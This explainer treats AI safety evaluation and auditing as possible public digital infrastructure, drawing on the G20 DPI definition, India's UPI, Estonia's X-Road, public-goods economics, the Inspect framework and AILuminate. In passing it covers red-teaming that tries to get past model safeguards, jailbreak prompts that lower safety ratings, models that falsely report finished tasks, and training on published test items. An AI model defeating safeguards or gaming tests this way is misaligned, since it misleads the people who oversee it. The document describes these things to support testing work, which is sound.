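# Safety evaluation and auditing of AI as public digital infrastructure

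## What do safety evaluation, auditing and digital public infrastructure mean?

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. AI auditing means independently checking what developers claim about the safety of their systems, and checking how they work. Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as national identity and payment networks, on which governments and businesses build their own services under public rules. AI developers currently do most safety testing themselves, and firms they choose and a few small government institutes do the rest. The question joining the two subjects is whether tests, incident reporting and audits could instead run as open, shared infrastructure.

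### One model, from training to use

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, with a defined way of scoring the result. Suppose a company is training a language model to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer without supervision. Its staff start running evaluations before training ends. To find out whether the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they might give it 300 problems in laboratory planning and count how many it solves. They want to measure its best performance, so they supply good tools, allow many attempts and switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. To measure a tendency, such as how often the model falsely reports that it has finished a task, they need to observe it under ordinary conditions, on tasks like those it will be given in use and preferably without signs that it is being tested.

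An evaluation suite is a set of evaluations together with the software that runs and scores them. The software affects the scores, because two teams that give the same model the same problems will report different results if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten. If a developer trains a model on published test items, by accident or on purpose, its score reflects memory more than ability. Testers therefore keep some items secret, as a held-out test.

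The company's own staff run most of these evaluations. Before a major release, the company may also give early access to an outside firm or to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute. The American one was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI until autumn 2026, and is now CAISSI. The evaluations produce scores and a description of the test conditions, which the public usually sees in a safety document that the company writes.

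A fixed set of test questions misses problems its writers did not think of. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. A company might give thirty specialists a few weeks to try to get past a model's safeguards, or run a second model that tries thousands of phrasings overnight. Employees, contractors and, for some models, government testers do this work and list the flaws they find. A flaw is a reproducible weakness in an AI system, whether or not it has caused harm yet. An empty list is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have been too short.

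An audit is an independent check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It covers the company as well as the model. Auditors might read the full logs behind a published score, interview engineers, and check whether managers followed the company's own rules after a bad result. They then judge whether the claims are accurate and the practices meet the standard. When such audits happen today, the developer usually chooses the auditor and decides how much access to give. An evaluator or auditor who is independent of the developer is called a third-party assessor.

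After release, other businesses build on the model. One of them makes software that summarises patients' notes for hospitals. In some countries, the company can first test the product in a sandbox, a supervised setting where rules may be relaxed or a regulator may give guidance. Suppose the software is in use and leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary. If a patient receives the drug and falls ill, that is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm. If a nurse catches the omission in time, it is a hazard, an event that could plausibly have caused harm. If a researcher shows that the model regularly drops allergies from notes longer than twenty pages, the researcher has found a flaw. Reports of the same defect may therefore go to the hospital's software supplier, a newspaper, a volunteer-run incident database or the developer's security inbox. A useful report records what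 happened, which version of the model was involved and what the conditions were. If the people who write the next evaluation see these reports, they could learn from all of them.

### What the G20 agreed, and two working examples

The digital economy ministers of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, agreed on a common description of digital public infrastructure (DPI) in Bengaluru on August 19, 2023. Few people had thought agreement possible seven months earlier, according to *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (Chaudhuri, 2023). The *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (G20, 2023) describes DPI as "a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable". Interoperable means that systems with different owners can exchange information and act on it. The systems "can be built on open standards", which are technical specifications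 that anyone may read and follow. They offer "equitable access" to public or private services "at societal scale", under legal frameworks and "enabling rules". The ministers named digital identity, payments and data sharing as basic examples.

The best-known payment system of this type is India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which started in 2016. A customer and a shopkeeper can use different apps and different banks, whereas in a closed-loop system both must use the same provider. To pay, the customer enters the shopkeeper's virtual ID in an app and approves the amount. UPI's operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), then instructs the customer's bank to debit the sum and the shopkeeper's bank to credit it. The shopkeeper receives the money at once, while the financial institutions settle their net balances in ten daily cycles. Copestake, Kirti and Martinez Peria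 (2025), in *Growing Retail Digital Payments*, count up to four organisations in such a transaction besides NPCI: two app providers and two banks. Technology firms can therefore compete on the quality of their apps without holding anyone's deposits.

Copestake and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of interoperability from the effect of simply having digital payments. A large financial technology firm had run a closed payment network and later joined UPI, so that its users and UPI's could pay each other. Because the firm had been stronger in some regions than in others, the change widened people's choice of payment partners by different amounts. Digital payments grew more where that choice widened more, both in absolute terms and relative to cash. This is good evidence that interoperability attracts users.

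UPI handled 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, according to NPCI data in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026), an Indian news-agency report. Most of these payments are small. UPI accounted for 86.7% of all payments by number in the first half of 2026 but 9.6% by value, according to Reserve Bank of India figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). The Reserve Bank regulates NPCI, a not-for-profit company. NPCI says it owns the platform, writes the rules, approves every bank and app that takes part, and may audit them.

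Estonia's X-Road carries data instead of money. CSIS's *Unpacking the Concept of Digital Public Infrastructure*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, describes it as open-source software that links the information systems of public and private organisations. Each member keeps its own records and runs a gateway, or security server. When a clinic needs an address from the population register, its gateway signs and encrypts the request and sends it directly to the register's gateway. That gateway checks that the register has given the clinic permission, returns the answer and logs the exchange. A central operator keeps the list of members, but the records do not pass through it. A new member connects once and can then request access to services across the network without building a separate link to each agency. The design is of interest for AI testing because developers are likewise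 unwilling to hand over their models, as are testers their held-out test items.

### Neighbouring terms

Digital public goods are open software, data, models, standards or content that anyone may reuse, whereas digital public infrastructure (DPI) is a system in operation. Under the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) playbook for governments, digital public goods must also respect privacy law, do no harm by design and help attain the UN's development goals. For example, the open-source identity platform MOSIP is a digital public good that more than ten countries have used, according to *How the DPG Standard and the Universal DPI Safeguards Framework* (Taneja, Stabilito and Illavarasan, 2026). Its code becomes infrastructure only when a country adds enrolment offices, laws, maintenance and a complaints process. DPI does not require open code, since the G20 framework allows proprietary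 components. An evaluation suite posted online under an open licence is a digital public good, but it may never become infrastructure if nobody maintains it.

Economists use "public good" to mean something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people cannot easily be kept from using, such as street lighting. A payment network can be digital public infrastructure without being a public good in this sense, because its operator can deny access.

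"Public AI" is about who owns and controls AI itself, and usually means publicly owned models and computing. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for it, defines it by public access, public accountability and permanent public goods. A publicly owned model would need safety testing like any other, and a shared testing system could serve both private and public models. The network does link public AI to safety, suggesting that public developers could work out safety practices that private companies then adopt or governments require.

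DPI also differs from ordinary government services. A tax office that puts its forms online offers a service, but nobody else can build on it. Both the public and private sectors use DPI, and UNDP notes that private firms, public bodies or partnerships of the two may lead its development. By this standard, a government institute that tests models for its own purposes and does not share its methods is not running DPI.

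### Five tests

The G20 wording yields five tests for any part of AI safety testing:

- **Shared use.** Do many organisations rely on the same system, and can they build their own services on it? UPI passes easily, with competing banks and apps on one network.
- **Open standards.** Can an outsider read the specifications and make something that works with the system? In AI testing these would be common formats for test items, results and incident reports.
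- **Equitable access.** Can a small company, a university or a poorer country use the system on terms comparable to those of the largest developer?
- **Societal scale.** Does the system cover most of the activity that matters? For payments, the number of users is a fair measure. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so for AI testing the share of important models and uses that the system reaches is a better one.
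- **Governance by public rules.** Do published rules, under law, settle who may join, who decides and how to appeal?

Requiring open standards is stricter than the definition the ministers signed, which says only that DPI "can be" built on them. UNDP dropped this qualification when it restated the definition in its playbook, and many readers now know the stronger version. UPI meets the requirement only in part, because its participants follow common specifications but one company controls entry.

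### Is the term too vague to guide policy?

A month before the ministers met, Gupta and Nair (2023) argued in *Unpacking Digital Public Infrastructure* that the concept had no settled definition. Many definitions, they found, list qualities DPI ought to have, such as being inclusive and accountable. Others list examples, usually identity, payments and social registries, and tend to favour cases with a reputation for success. Supporters in richer countries mostly hope to limit the power of large technology companies over essential systems, while those in poorer countries hope to deliver services faster, often with private companies in a leading role. Gupta and Nair feared that governments would not ask whether DPI suits a given sector and would overlook unwelcome evidence, including studies linking biometric checks in India's welfare system to the wrongful exclusion of claimants.

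The G20 text still leaves digital public infrastructure (DPI) hard to define. It combines desirable qualities with examples, and the ministers called DPI an "evolving concept" that countries may adapt and rename.

One practical reply is to set the label aside and apply the five tests one at a time. A national evaluation suite might have open specifications and fair access for small firms, yet cover only two of the ten most widely used models and have no published rules on who may change the tests. A government can act on those findings, but would learn very little from a ruling on whether the suite is "really" DPI. This reply addresses the complaint about vagueness, but does less to answer the one about favourable examples, because both sides of a payment want it to go through, while a developer may be better off if a safety test misses something. UPI's growth is therefore weak evidence that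 the same design would work for AI testing, and a testing system could pass all five tests and still measure danger badly.

### The UN's list of risks

Security and human rights also appear in the G20 definition, and the United Nations has worked them out in more detail. The Universal DPI Safeguards initiative, which the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy and UNDP launched in September 2023, published the first version of its Universal DPI Safeguards Framework a year later. The framework is guidance, with no force of law. According to the Universal DPI Safeguards initiative's *Universal DPI Safeguards Hub*, it matches 13 risks with 18 principles and about 300 recommended processes and practices, and assigns these to governments, regulators and other responsible bodies at five stages from first conception to daily operation. The Universal DPI Safeguards initiative's *Risks* gives the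 full list:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Safety | Privacy vulnerability; digital insecurity; physical insecurity; lack of recourse |
| Inclusion | Discrimination; unequal access; exclusion; disempowerment |
| Structural vulnerabilities | Digital distrust; weak rule of law; weak institutions; technical shortcomings; unsustainability |

The drafters had identity cards, payments and public services in mind, and the inclusion risks fit those best. Some of the safety risks also apply directly to AI testing. Incident reports can contain medical or other personal details, and a security breach could expose a whole store of held-out tests.

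The structural risks may matter most for a testing system. The Universal DPI Safeguards initiative's *Risks to Structural Vulnerabilities* warns, under "weak rule of law", that DPI can amplify the power of those who control it until they escape ordinary checks and balances. This is close to what political scientists call capture, where a public body or standard comes to serve the interests of those it should check, or of those in power. "Weak institutions" covers overseers who lack the staff, money or mandate to do their job, and "unsustainability" includes dependence on a single supplier.

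Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, judged existing ways of assessing DPI inadequate and called for a human rights impact assessment specific to DPI. The UN framework, however, directly addresses the worry that governments adopt DPI without asking whether they need it. It recommends that planners compare DPI with other policy options at the first stage, on cost, inclusiveness, capacity to grow and unintended consequences.

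## Which parts of AI safety testing are public goods?

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who have not paid. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. Cowen's *Public Goods* gives the example of a fireworks show. Neighbours can watch from their windows, so the organiser cannot charge them, and the show may never take place even if they would all enjoy it. Enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding.

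The two properties combine into four types of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives an international example of each. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good, both rival and excludable. A satellite network is a club good, because its owner can shut people out but members do not use it up. Fish in the ocean are a common resource, because nobody can easily keep boats away and every catch leaves fewer fish. A stable climate is a public good, neither rival nor excludable.

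AI safety testing draws on all four types:

| Component | Does use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Nearest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test software | No | Only until publication | Public good once open |
| Published test items | Reading does not; training on them does | No | Common resource |
| Held-out items | Yes, a little with each exposure | Yes | Between a club good and a private good |
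| Incident data | No | Only until publication | Public good once published |
| Expert red-teamers | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Access to a developer's model | Hardly, apart from computing and staff time | Yes | Club good |

### Software, tests and incident reports

Test software comes closest to the textbook definition of a public good. Anyone can copy it without taking it away from its author, and once the code is public under an open licence, nobody can easily withdraw it. But maintaining it takes programmers' time, and a day spent adapting it to a new model cannot be spent on anything else.

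Published test items are easy to copy, but they can lose their value as tests. Any number of researchers can read an item without making it less useful, but once a developer trains a model on it, nobody can use it to test that model reliably.

The owner of held-out test items can keep them secret, but using them risks exposing them. When a tester asks a secret question of a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer could record it. Each extra organisation that holds the items adds people who might leak them. The owner therefore has to limit who holds a secret test and how often testers use it, which isn't necessary for software.

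Keeping a test secret also offers limited protection, because a secret test can still reward the wrong things. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of customers. They compared tests with public items and scoring weights to tests with both hidden. Hiding them narrowed the gap between a model's score and its customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights rewarded. The researchers offer this result as a source of hypotheses, since it depends partly on how they built the market.

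Any number of people can use incident data without using it up. If one hospital reports that a model drops allergies from patients' notes, every other hospital using the model can watch for the error. But the hospital that reports bears the embarrassment and legal risk while others get most of the benefit, and it can choose not to report. The difficulty is getting the data published, with patients' details removed.

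### Experts, computing power and access

An expert who spends an hour attacking one model cannot spend the same hour on another. Blomquist and colleagues classify specialist talent, computing and research funding as both rival and excludable, so making them "open" does not allow the same supply to support more testing.

Computing has become a large cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a project that compares AI agents under common conditions, using standard tests called benchmarks. It spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Running each combination eight times, enough to show how consistently the agents perform, would cost about $320,000.

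The results of those runs are not rival, though. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model, because earlier testers published only one number and kept the details. A Hugging Face article proposes that testers publish full logs in a common format, and estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the techniques for shortening tests combined. The size of the saving is uncertain, because the article gives no calculation and promotes a format that its authors use. But reusing results does save money wherever testers can trust one another's runs.

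One tester's access to a model takes little from another's, but the developer can refuse access, and governments can intervene too. In early September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported. The company promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Later that month, the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By October 11, the administration had dropped its request that developers hold models back, according to a newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

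Even when a developer admits outside testers, it usually gives them only partial access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. Without that access, it is hard to judge whether internal safeguards work.

One proposal would turn a little of this access into a public good. *Position* (2025) calls for a law requiring leading developers to release small "analog" versions of their models. This would take one extra round of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Researchers anywhere could then study the small model without permission. Methods for inspecting or correcting it might well work on the large model too. Tests of its dangerous abilities would be a less reliable guide to the large model, which may be able to do things that the small one cannot.

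### A worked example of free-riding

Suppose an evaluation suite costs 10 units to build and would be worth 3 units to each of ten organisations. Together they would gain 30 units, or 20 after paying for it. But any organisation that built it alone would pay 10 and receive 3, so none builds it.

They could agree to pay 1 unit each, which would leave each with a net gain of 2. But if one organisation refuses and the other nine build the suite anyway, the one that refused gains 3. The nine pay about 1.1 each and still have a net gain. If several organisations refuse for this reason, the suite doesn't get built.

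Now suppose that the suite depends on secret items, and that a leak halves its value. A second leak halves it again. If the ten can foresee these leaks, they have less reason to build:

| | Value to each | Value to all ten | Net gain after cost | Smallest group that could cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 3 | 30 | 20 | 4 |
| One leak | 1.5 | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Two leaks | 0.75 | 7.5 | −2.5 | None |

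Publishing a test suite can therefore reduce its total value. If publishing the items has the same effect as one leak, a public suite that serves all ten organisations is worth 15 units in total, while a secret suite that serves six of them is worth 18. Test software, by contrast, loses no value when more people have it, so serving all ten is always better than serving six.

A private company could also supply the suite in this example if it could exclude nonpayers. It could charge each organisation 2 units, collect 20 and make a profit. But that price would turn away a small university that valued the suite at only 1 unit, even though serving it would cost almost nothing. Free-riding also matters less if one user values the suite enough to fund it alone. A government that valued it at 12 units would build it and let the other nine organisations benefit. Blomquist and colleagues, following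 the economist Mancur Olson, call actors in this position a "privileged group" and suggest that powerful states may play that role in AI safety.

An evaluation suite also needs regular renewal. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation work as a stock that loses part of its value each period as models, tasks and standards change. In its model, the stock holds steady when new work exactly replaces the value lost. For example, a suite worth 10 units needs 1 unit of new work a year if it loses a tenth of its value annually, and 5 units if it loses half. A one-off grant would pay for the launch but not for this upkeep, so the suite would lose value over time.

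### Is AI safety a global public good?

Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen researchers from Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, addressed this question in March 2025. They argue for calling AI safety a public good because a company pays the full cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so markets may provide too little safety. Countries are likewise tempted to wait for others to pay. Rival countries may also fear that while they spend money on safety, an adversary will spend the same amount on military or economic advantage.

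Preventing AI catastrophes protects everyone, and no country can be excluded from that protection. But the software, experts and institutions that help prevent them may still be rival or excludable. A government can therefore accept that AI safety is a public good and still have to buy red-teamers' time at the market price.

Different types of safety work also need different funding. Common testing standards need many contributors, partly because developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Basic monitoring is only as strong as it is in the weakest country, so money may do the most good where capacity is lowest. A new way of proving that a system behaves as intended only has to be invented once, which is a reason to concentrate money on a few strong research teams.

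The most serious limit they find in the framing is that it can dilute responsibility. If safety is everyone's task, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may escape particular blame. And if ten parties benefit from a test, a developer whose model creates the danger is not in the same position as the others. If taxpayers fund the test suite, that developer gets for free something the law could have required it to pay for.

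The framing might also discourage private investment, if companies expect to pay for safety research and then have to give away the results. Some safety tools also improve AI systems as well as checking them. Blomquist and colleagues list testing protocols and incident-response rules as work that developers can separate from making models more capable. They list evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning as work that developers can't separate in this way. A state might share the first kind of work with a rival and withhold the second, so "evaluation" is too broad a category for a sharing agreement.

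Fairness between countries is another difficulty. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their development, as some saw emissions limits in climate talks, and powerful states could write supposedly universal rules to suit themselves. Blomquist and colleagues do not recommend specific policies, but they suggest that national and regional arrangements might come first and grow into international ones, as happened in nuclear and aviation safety.

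Markets can also fail here for reasons other than free-riding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of sexual images made without their consent, rather than on the developer. Publicly funded tests would reveal some of these harms, but making the developer pay for them would take liability or regulation.

### The case for public funding of evaluation

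Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, apply the same economics to benchmarks. They write a model's score as its true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random error divided by the benchmark's validity:

score = quality + bias + error ÷ validity

Halving validity doubles the typical random error in a score, because the error is divided by validity. Validity depends on how well the items separate the best models from one another. An item that all the leading models solve, or all fail, cannot separate them. As models improve, only very hard items remain useful, and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang therefore assume that the cost of each useful item rises faster and faster.

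Esposito and Zhang also assume that whoever builds a benchmark captures only a fraction of its value to society. A private builder stops investing when its share of the value from further spending no longer covers the cost, even if society would gain from more. In the worked example, a single organisation that builds the suite captures 3 of the 30 units, or a tenth. The conclusion that private builders invest too little follows from this assumption. Esposito and Zhang leave open how large the fraction is in practice, so their model shows that investment falls short but not by how much.

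Esposito and Zhang studied the pay of people who write and judge difficult items. Their data come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these people earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50% for those with the scarcest credentials on the hardest tasks, and almost nothing for those on routine tasks. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest.

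The gradient is good evidence that difficult evaluation work commands a higher price on this platform. It is weaker evidence about safety testing, because the tasks include ordinary training work and all the data come from one company. Esposito is also that company's chief economist, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor profile, *Mark Esposito*. According to micro1's *Ali Ansari*, the first author of *No Last Mile* is the company's founder and chief executive, and the company sells expert data and evaluation to leading AI developers. It therefore stands to benefit from a finding that expert evaluators are scarce and will remain in demand.

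The case for public money rests on the benchmark, whose results many people can use. High pay alone does not justify government intervention. Surgeons are also scarce and well paid, but their work is not a public good. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that their pay data do not measure the benchmark's value to society. Their forecast of rising costs also depends on people continuing to write the hardest items. The cost might fall if AI systems could write and check such items reliably.

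The proposal calls for publicly funded institutes, protected by law from the companies they test, to maintain benchmarks the way national laboratories maintain measurement standards. The institutes would keep current test items secret and publish everything else: who governs the benchmark, how they choose item writers, how they check for leaks and when they retire old items. This fits the worked example, since it keeps secret only what exposure would damage. It also qualifies the description of a benchmark as a public good, because the items would be excludable and the public good would be the trustworthy scores.

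### The case for competing private evaluators

Defenders of private provision reply that a public institute would be slow. Competing evaluators have a reason to develop new tests quickly, and can pay scarce experts the market rate without waiting for civil service salary scales to change. The micro1 figures partly support this argument, since one company found more than 1,000 professionals in four fields by paying many of them a premium. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* favours such a market, with the government providing public tools, accrediting evaluators and brokering their relations with AI companies.

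The existing market is too small to show what competition can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public safety documents from leading developers and found that 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly. Most of their funding came from a small set of donors, companies and governments, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

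Donors support work that customers do not buy. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* observes that safety-focused funding lets evaluators look for more distant risks than the narrow market for assurance can cover. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. The free-rider example would lead us to expect this dependence on donors, since many people benefit from the tests but few have a reason to pay for them.

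A private scheme can overcome free-riding if nobody may opt out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that governments could make AI developers buy insurance. If the developers jointly owned the insurer, they would in effect share the cost of safety research, because research that prevented accidents would also reduce claims. The money and management would be private, but the scheme would depend on a law requiring developers to join.

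Public provision also has weaknesses. A government can pay the 10 units for a suite, but its money does not create more experts, and it must compete for those who exist. Public funding does not guarantee access either, as Britain's institute discovered in September. Unlike a private evaluator, which can only ask for access, a government can pass a law requiring it, at least for companies in its jurisdiction.

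Competition also provides redundancy, which the worked example leaves out. Ten evaluators that each built a suite would spend 100 units, compared with 10 for one shared suite, but a leak or blind spot in the shared suite would affect everyone who relied on it. Suppose each suite has a one-in-ten chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. Two suites would both leak in the same year about once a century, and they would cost 20 units instead of 100. Most of the protection therefore comes from the second suite, as long as a different team writes it and stores it separately.

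## How would shared evaluation suites work?

Test software comes closer to a public good than anything else in AI safety testing. A leading example is Inspect, a framework for evaluating language models that the British government's AI Security Institute released in May 2024. Its MIT licence, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), lets anyone copy, change or sell the code. A shared suite also needs test items, people to maintain them, and rules about who may see what.

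### One evaluation, step by step

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, the framework's documentation, explains the method with a capture-the-flag exercise. In this test of hacking skill, a model explores a computer system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. A run has five parts:

1. The dataset is a table. Each row holds an input, which here describes the challenge, and a target, which is the correct flag. A row can also supply files for the model to examine.
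2. The solver gets an answer from the model. For a simple quiz, it sends each question once and collects the reply. For the hacking exercise, it runs an agent loop, in which the model reasons about its next step, issues a command, reads the result and starts again. In the documentation's example, the model can use a command line and Python, may submit up to three answers and has a limit on the number of messages.
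3. The model's commands run in an isolated environment, such as a container, which is a sealed-off space on a computer. The model can then attack its practice target without reaching the tester's own files. Engineers also call this a sandbox, but it is unrelated to the supervised product trials of the same name.
4. The scorer marks the answer. Here the model passes if the correct flag appears in its submission. Free-form answers are harder to mark, so Inspect can pass them to another model for comparison with the target. Unless the tester names a different grader, the tested model marks its own work.
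5. The log keeps the transcript of each attempt along with the scores. A tester can read it to find out whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task or ran into a broken tool.

The UK AI Security Institute found that existing isolated environments might run Python safely but block access to the internet or the file system, so its engineers built their own plugins and released them as open source.

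Settings such as the message limit affect the score, so the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers report the system's version, its environment, how they drew out its abilities and what counted as success. The document sets out research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries.

Because the parts are separate, other testers can reuse them. A university in Nairobi could replace the dataset with questions in Swahili, keep everything else, and run the test on models from more than 20 providers. Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* cites features that Apollo lacked, such as web-browsing tools, and a development team that often answered complex questions within minutes or hours. That support depends on somebody paying the team, even though the software is free.

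### Who maintains the tests?

Inspect has no fixed set of tests; a separate library, Inspect Evals, supplies them. The institute founded the library in 2024 with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (July 2025) counted more than 70 evaluations in the library, which now has over 120.

Arcadia Impact used to maintain the inspect-evals library under contract to the UK AI Security Institute, according to Jay, the library's head of technology and standards at the time. The institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on November 23, lists Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the current maintainer.

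As the Inspect Evals library grew, its maintainers had to change its design. They had kept every evaluation in one software package, but the evaluations needed conflicting versions of other software, and thorough quality checks discouraged people from contributing. Since May 8, 2026, contributors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories and submitted a short listing that points to them. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the checks on these listings as "fairly minimal". Most quality results are there to inform users and don't block a listing. The maintainers accept changes to the library's own code only from people they have approved in advance, but anyone can report a fault and upload a log that shows it.

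The register resembles Estonia's X-Road, where members keep their own records and a central operator keeps the list. The register makes contributing easier, but users have to judge whether a listed test is good themselves, and its owner may stop maintaining it.

AILuminate is a single graded benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry-backed consortium. According to MLCommons, it covers 12 hazard categories and has, for each language, 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Each item is one prompt and one response, so the benchmark misses harms that build up over a long conversation. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, developers can practice on the public prompts but may publish results under the MLCommons name only after an official test, which uses the private prompts and a private grading system.

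Every grade except the top one depends on how a system compares with a reference system. "Good" means the system gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference, and "Poor" means it gives more than three times as many. If the reference gives 240 violating responses to 12,000 prompts, a system that gives 120 to 360 is "Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a rate under 0.1%, which is fewer than 12 responses in this example. A buyer who sees "Good" therefore learns how a product compares with the reference, but not whether its failure rate is acceptable for a hospital or a school.

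Several leading models earned safety ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Every model tested became less safe when testers used prompts designed to defeat the safeguards.

Singapore's Project Moonshot is a toolkit for companies that build applications on language models. It combines benchmarks with red-teaming and has a web interface for people who don't write code. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, publishes it under an open licence. Moonshot also runs tests from the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The *Starter Kit* covers five risks, including false answers and data leaks, and draws on a pilot with more than 30 companies.

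| | Inspect and Inspect Evals | AILuminate | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Researchers and evaluators of advanced models | Model developers and buyers | Companies building applications |
| Openness | Open framework and public tests | Public practice prompts; secret official prompts and grader | Open toolkit; some of its tests come from elsewhere |
| Governance | Government institute with Meridian Labs; a nonprofit maintains the library | Industry-backed nonprofit consortium | Foundation set up by a government |
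| Size or use | Over 120 evaluations in the library | 24,000 prompts per language; published English and French results | 308 GitHub stars in February 2026 |

GitHub stars, which users give to software they like, are a weak measure of use because a company can run Moonshot without giving it one. AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023) describes version 0.7.6 as a beta, though the foundation has also announced a general release. The three projects overlap less than they might seem to in the table. For instance, Moonshot can already run AILuminate's safety benchmark, so a Singaporean company can use an American consortium's test without building a new connection.

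### How precise is a score?

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 40 of 400 test items, a failure rate of 10%. Another 400 items of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different figure. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

standard error = √(failure rate × success rate ÷ number of items) = √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.015

The standard error is 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 7% to 13%.

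Suppose a rival model fails 52 items, or 13%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.7²), or about 2.3 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the test cannot establish which model is safer.

With about 870 items per model, the same observed gap would just reach statistical significance at the usual 95% level. Testers would need about 1,770 items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.4 points if every prompt supplied separate information. But prompts written to the same specification may partly repeat one another, which would lower the precision.

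Testers can often do better without adding items, because both models usually take the same test. Here are two ways in which the models could have produced exactly the same scores:

| | Both models fail | Only the first fails | Only the rival fails | Standard error of the 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same failures | 35 items | 5 | 17 | 1.2 points |
| Mostly different failures | 10 items | 30 | 42 | 2.1 points |

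In the top row, the models' results differ on only 22 items, and the rival does worse on 17 of them. If the models were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. In the bottom row, the split could easily be due to chance. A reader who has only the two percentages cannot tell which row applies. This is a strong reason to publish the results for each item.

A perfect score also leaves some doubt. A model that passes all 400 items could still have a true failure rate of about 0.75%. This figure comes from a standard rule that divides three by the number of items.

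These calculations assume the grader is right. MLCommons (2026) cites research by Messing in which disagreement between graders over particular items accounted for 44 to 61% of the total variation in safety measurements. Adding items does not remove a grader's consistent bias, so MLCommons plans to send ambiguous cases to qualified people.

### How open tests lose their value

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe an early sign, from 2023, that a model had trained on published test items. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved all ten older programming-contest problems but none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older answers.

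More recent evidence comes from BenchRisk, a framework that rates benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail. MLCommons reports that the median longevity score across 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100. Its own benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75, helped by private prompts and reserve sets. MLCommons has an interest in that comparison, and the longevity score rates a benchmark's defences rather than counting leaked items. Even so, the low median suggests that most test builders have done little to keep their tests useful over time.

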